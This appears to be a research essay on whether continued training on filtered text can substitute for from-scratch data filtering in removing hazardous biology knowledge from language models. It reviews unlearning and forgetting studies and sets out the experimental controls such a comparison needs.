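Newatia and colleagues examined a house-number classifier while RELOAD removed the digit 8 from it. After the single ascent step, the network's top prediction for an image of an 8 was still 8. The top prediction changed to another digit only after the reset. Fine-tuning then restored the network's ability to tell the remaining digits apart.

The erasing step doesn't always do all the forgetting. In a second run of the same experiment, the reset wiped out what the network knew about digits in general but left it labelling everything as 8, the class it was supposed to forget. It stopped doing so only during fine-tuning, presumably because none of the retained images had that label. Triantafillou and colleagues also note that the repair phase can cause some forgetting in the competition.

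Weight decay can also make retain-only fine-tuning slowly erase information while it repairs the model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that retain-only fine-tuning with a stronger decay forgot more and resisted recovery better than several methods with a forgetting term. This is surprising because, under plain gradient descent, their settings would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.04% in 100 epochs. One likely reason is that they used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the gradient of each weight separately. In its standard form, Adam can move a weight that the data barely affect by nearly the full learning rate at every step, even if the decay is tiny. Over about 38,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, that adds up to as much as 0.39, larger than most weights in such a network.

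CF-k is the main exception. It has no separate erasing step, but it closed 84% of the gap when forgetting a whole class and removed much of the confusion between cats and dogs. In both cases, training on the retained data pushed the network to change its predictions on the forgotten images, either because no retained image had the old label or because similar images had a different label. On a random selection of CIFAR-100 images, where the retained data had no such effect, CF-k stayed about 18 points from the reference.

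## What the results say about continuing training on filtered text

Training a large language model from scratch on filtered text takes a lot of compute, so a researcher might instead test a filter by continuing to train an existing model on that text. If the model hardly changes, the researcher might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that filtering achieves little.

The unlearning results suggest that a small change in a model after continued training on filtered text is weak evidence about the filter. Such training is retain-only fine-tuning on a larger scale. If retain-only fine-tuning leaves most knowledge in place, continued training on filtered text should not reproduce the effect of training from scratch on filtered text. This argument is weaker for long training runs, because the benchmarks use short ones, often on familiar text, and some knowledge does fade when a model trains on other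 things for long enough.

### What filtering from the start achieves

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models with and without text on hazardous biology. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a final stage, called annealing, with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. The filter used a list of key terms that another language model had extracted from WMDP's biology forget corpus. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the first stage and 9% in the final one. The mild version ran a small classifier on those documents and restored the ones it classified as harmless. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

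A model can score 46% on WMDP by always picking the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues used two versions that are harder to guess. One drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

| Filter in first stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
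|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

The filtered models all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they could not compare the options, but between 34% and 37% when they could. A target of 25% is therefore probably too low for a multiple-choice test. A method that lowered the unfiltered model's score from 43.0% to 35.4% would close the whole gap to the strictly filtered model, but only 42% of the gap to guessing.

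When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's biology forget corpus for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, the filtered models also learned less of the missing knowledge than any model protected only after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, though it quickly undid an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

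Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge while trying to keep biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from scratch, hiding individual medical tokens or excluding them from the loss rather than dropping whole documents. Their largest model then scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in performance on the subjects it was meant to keep.

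They also estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with hidden tokens, it was about 1/7,000 of the compute the filtered model had used, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. The 1/7,000 figure is uncertain because their models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so it presumably comes from extending a trend line. But the advantage over document filtering is large, and both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew.

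### The run that would test the shortcut

O'Brien and colleagues trained all four of their filtered models on filtered text in both stages, and they report no model that trained on unfiltered text first and filtered text afterwards. Rathi and Radford's main comparisons use only models trained from scratch. These experiments show what filtering from the start of training can do, but they don't measure how close a model first trained on unfiltered text would come to that if its training continued on filtered text.

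One extra run could test continued training on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and a checkpoint of their unfiltered model from after the first 500 billion tokens. Somebody could train that checkpoint on a filtered version of the last 50 billion tokens, using about one eleventh of the compute of a full training run. The result could be compared with the released unfiltered model, which went through the same final stage without a filter, and with the models trained on filtered text from the start.

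The experiment could show whether continuing training on filtered text closes most of the gap between the unfiltered and strictly filtered models or hardly any of it, but it could not reliably distinguish closing 20% of the gap from closing 30%. The gap is 7.6 points on multiple choice and 11.9 points when the answers are scored separately, while the margin of error on a single score is about three points.

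### How a long continuation differs from the benchmarks

| | Typical benchmark run | Long filtered continuation | Effect on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | a few to a few hundred updates | billions of tokens | more |
| Learning rate | about 0.00001 in TOFU | 0.0001 or higher during pretraining | more |
| Training text | often text the model has already fitted | mostly new text | more |
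| Knowledge to be forgotten | often added just before the test | repeated throughout pretraining | less |
| Related material | depends on the retain set | whatever the filter misses, plus neighbouring subjects | less |

The proposed 50-billion-token run would process over 30,000 times as many tokens as a typical WMDP unlearning run. Using new text also matters, because the argument that a fitted model has almost no gradient on its retained data doesn't apply to documents the model has never trained on.

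The filter's mistakes, however, could do more harm when a trained model continues training on filtered text than when a new model is trained on filtered text from scratch. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents, so even a little leftover text can have an effect. A few leftover passages on a hazardous topic might be too little to teach a new model much, yet enough to bring back what a trained model had already learned. Neither O'Brien and colleagues' models nor Rathi and Radford's main comparisons test this, so it remains a guess.

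### How fast unrepeated material fades

The best evidence that long training can remove knowledge comes from work on benchmark questions that leak into training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained an unfinished checkpoint of OLMo-7B on benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy on those questions by an average of 17 percentage points. They then resumed ordinary pretraining, and after 25,000 steps, 87% of the gain had disappeared.

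Further training closed 87% of the gap without any forgetting term. This took roughly 100 billion tokens at OLMo's usual batch size of about four million tokens. In a much smaller model with 124 million weights, even questions repeated 144 times had no detectable effect after about 12.5 billion tokens of further training. Bordt and colleagues found that new text was important for this forgetting. Weight decay also contributed, but the models forgot faster than expected from weight decay alone.

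Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the same kind of fading in invented facts. They wrote passages about things like the fortieth government of Mars and inserted each one into OLMo's training data ten times, once every 100 steps. They then continued with ordinary text for 1,500 steps and tracked how much of the gain in the facts' log-probability remained. It fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

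```
share of the gain that remains after t steps  ≈  a · log10(T / t)

a  =  how much is lost with each tenfold increase in steps
T  =  the number of steps after which nothing remains
```

For exact wording in the 500-billion-token checkpoint, with the same passage repeated each time, a was 0.25 and T works out at about 25,000. (Chang and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, but their numbers only fit together if it is 10.)

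| Steps since the last repetition | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 0% |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues measured. They agree fairly well with Bordt and colleagues, who found that most of the gain had disappeared after 25,000 steps of training the same kind of model, although one experiment measured log-probability and the other accuracy.

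The number of tokens before knowledge was completely lost varied a lot with the type of knowledge and the stage of training. Depending on the test, Chang and colleagues' estimates run from about 90 to 760 billion tokens for the 500-billion-token checkpoint and from about 210 billion to 1.1 trillion for a checkpoint three times further into training. The later checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly because its learning rate was lower. When they trained both checkpoints at the same constant rate, the later one forgot no more slowly. Forgetting is therefore likely to be slow when a developer continues training a finished model at a low learning rate. With batches a sixteenth of the usual size, complete loss took dozens of times fewer tokens, so token counts are hard to interpret without the number of updates.

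In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with about one billion weights on 100 billion tokens, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. For all three kinds of text, the finished model showed no sign of memorisation when the insertions were made only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they were made only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

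In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that is almost exactly retain-only fine-tuning. They trained a speech-recognition model on a standard dataset plus some planted examples, each repeated 20 times. After 50,000 steps they removed the planted examples and continued training on the rest. They measured memorization by exposure, which falls by one each time an example becomes twice as hard to guess.

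| Steps after removal | Exposure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | about 65% |
| 50,000 | about 2 | about 92% |

The shares depend on the assumption that an example the model never trained on would have an exposure of about 1, as it did in the language-model test. There, a 110-million-weight model trained on a single batch of random strings, and exposure fell from about 2 to 1 within 10,000 steps.

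Retain-only training can remove memorised examples, even when the model has already seen the remaining text. But the speech model was still in ordinary training, and its planted examples had little in common with the rest of the data. Jagielski and colleagues also cite earlier work on small datasets in which continued training was too slow to make a model forget.

### Rare strings and widely repeated facts

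In all these experiments, the researchers planted specific texts, and the clearest fading followed a limited period of exposure. By contrast, a model encounters hazardous biology throughout training and in many different wordings. Documents with at least two of O'Brien and colleagues' key terms made up about 8% of their web text. Many of these documents were harmless, but the figure gives an idea of how often a model encounters the subject and its vocabulary.

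Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered examples best when the repetitions were spread throughout training, even better than when they were concentrated near the end. Wei and colleagues found instead that models remembered text better when it was inserted in the last quarter of training than when it was spread throughout. The studies differ in model size, training length and kind of text, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. In both, however, models remembered examples that kept recurring better than examples whose repetitions stopped early.

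Forgetting also takes longer when a model has trained on the data more times. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which photographs an image classifier had trained on. When the classifier had trained on the photographs ten times, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps of further training to fall below 70%. When it had trained on them once, the precision was already below 70% within 200 steps.

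In the mechanism Chang and colleagues suggest, each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little, and the gain then fades. Gains accumulate if the next encounter comes before the previous gain has disappeared, so a fact that appears very rarely may never build up enough to affect the model's answers. They also found that gains from paraphrased passages usually faded more slowly than gains from identical ones, and common facts appear in many wordings.

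Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fact appears once in every 100 million tokens of a two-trillion-token training run. The model would encounter it 20,000 times, compared with ten times for Chang and colleagues' Martian government. The 25,000-step estimate would be unreliable for such a fact. The logarithmic pattern may still hold, but the accumulated gain could be much larger, and other knowledge that depends on the fact may help the model retain it.

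Bordt and colleagues' calculations suggest that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training. This is plausible for individual documents, but it doesn't imply that the models have forgotten the facts in those documents, since later documents usually repeated the common facts.

The case against continuing training on filtered text is therefore weakest for a rare string or a document that appeared a few times early in training. A run of 100 billion tokens at a pretraining learning rate might remove such text almost as well as training from scratch on filtered data. The evidence on fading gives no comparable rate for a well-covered subject, and the effect of repetition suggests that the model would keep much of its knowledge of that subject.

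### An example with four models

Suppose a researcher tests a filter for hazardous biology on a four-choice test. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing checkpoint | 45% |
| Checkpoint after more training on unfiltered text | 48% |
| Checkpoint after the same amount of training on filtered text | 44% |
| Model trained from scratch on filtered text | 27% |

Three differences matter:

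```
unfiltered continuation − filtered continuation    48 − 44  =   4 points
filtered continuation − from-scratch filtering     44 − 27  =  17 points
unfiltered continuation − from-scratch filtering   48 − 27  =  21 points
```

The 4-point difference measures the knowledge that the extra training would have added or refreshed without the filter. The 17 points measure the knowledge already in the checkpoint that continued training on filtered text did not remove. If the researcher reported 4 points as the effect of filtering, they would understate the effect of filtering from the start by a factor of about five.

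The share of the gap closed is even lower, at 6%, because the filtered continuation lowered the checkpoint's score by one point out of a possible 18. That is the right figure for judging how much knowledge the extra training removed, but 4 out of 21, or 19%, is a better measure of how much of the benefit of from-scratch filtering the continuation reproduced.

Filtered continuation would be a much better substitute if the checkpoint knew almost nothing about the topic, for example because the topic was a discovery made after the checkpoint's training data ended. If the checkpoint and the filtered continuation then both scored 28% and the unfiltered continuation scored 40%, the 12-point difference would be close to the full effect of filtering.

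A researcher might also be able to save up to a quarter of the compute by starting from an early checkpoint and training on filtered text from there. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that text from the first quarter of training may leave little trace by the end. But their inserted text made up only 0.08% of the training data, so a broad subject might leave a more lasting trace.

### The controls such a study needs

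The researcher in the example needs a second run that continues training on unfiltered text. Without it, the researcher would see only a fall from 45% to 44% and could not tell whether the extra training would otherwise have raised the score. Both runs should start from the same weights and use the same learning rates, batch sizes and number of tokens, with other text replacing the removed documents in the filtered run. Chang and colleagues also restored the training algorithm's internal state when they resumed from a checkpoint, which avoids a sudden change that could cause forgetting.

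A difference of 4 points is barely larger than the margin of error, which is about 3.9 points for the difference between two independent scores near 45% on a test as long as WMDP's biology part. Comparing the models question by question should reduce this margin, and repeating the runs with the training text in different orders would show how much the order affects the result.

A study also needs a from-scratch reference. If a full-sized one takes too much compute, a small one is much better than none. The researcher would then train all the models at the small size, including the two continuations, because a small reference can't be compared directly with a large continued model. Two results suggest that such a study would overstate how well filtered continuation works at full size. Rathi and Radford found that from-scratch filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Bordt and colleagues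 found that OLMo-1B forgot benchmark questions about as much in 3,500 steps as OLMo-7B did in 25,000.

The last control tests how quickly the knowledge returns. Suppose the continued model in the example had fallen all the way to 27%. The researcher could fine-tune it and the from-scratch model on the same biology papers, testing both at regular intervals. If the continued model climbed back to 44% in 100 steps and the from-scratch model needed thousands, the knowledge would still have been in the continued model's weights. The comparison could usefully run for about 10,000 steps, as O'Brien and colleagues' test did. The researcher could also fine-tune both models on harmless text, since fine-tuning on harmless data revealed suppressed knowledge in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers.

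The evidence on fading needs the same check, because Bordt and colleagues' 87% measures only a fall in accuracy. Wei and colleagues say their memorisation tests give a lower bound on what a model has stored. Jagielski and colleagues used more sensitive attacks but say these cannot prove that a model has forgotten anything.

### Behaviour is a separate question

Continuing training on filtered text may change a model's behavior much more than its knowledge. A model can stop giving harmful answers because it has picked up a different style, as may have happened when fine-tuning on novels reduced such answers in the OPT models. A large fall in rude or harmful replies therefore does not show that the model has lost facts at the same rate.

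Filtering data before training from scratch is also less reliable for changing behaviour than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two groups who filtered toxic or harmful text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the models were sometimes easier to attack in certain ways. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes precise scientific facts because they come from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford had a more encouraging result for refusals. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions and generalised from that training better than an unfiltered model did.
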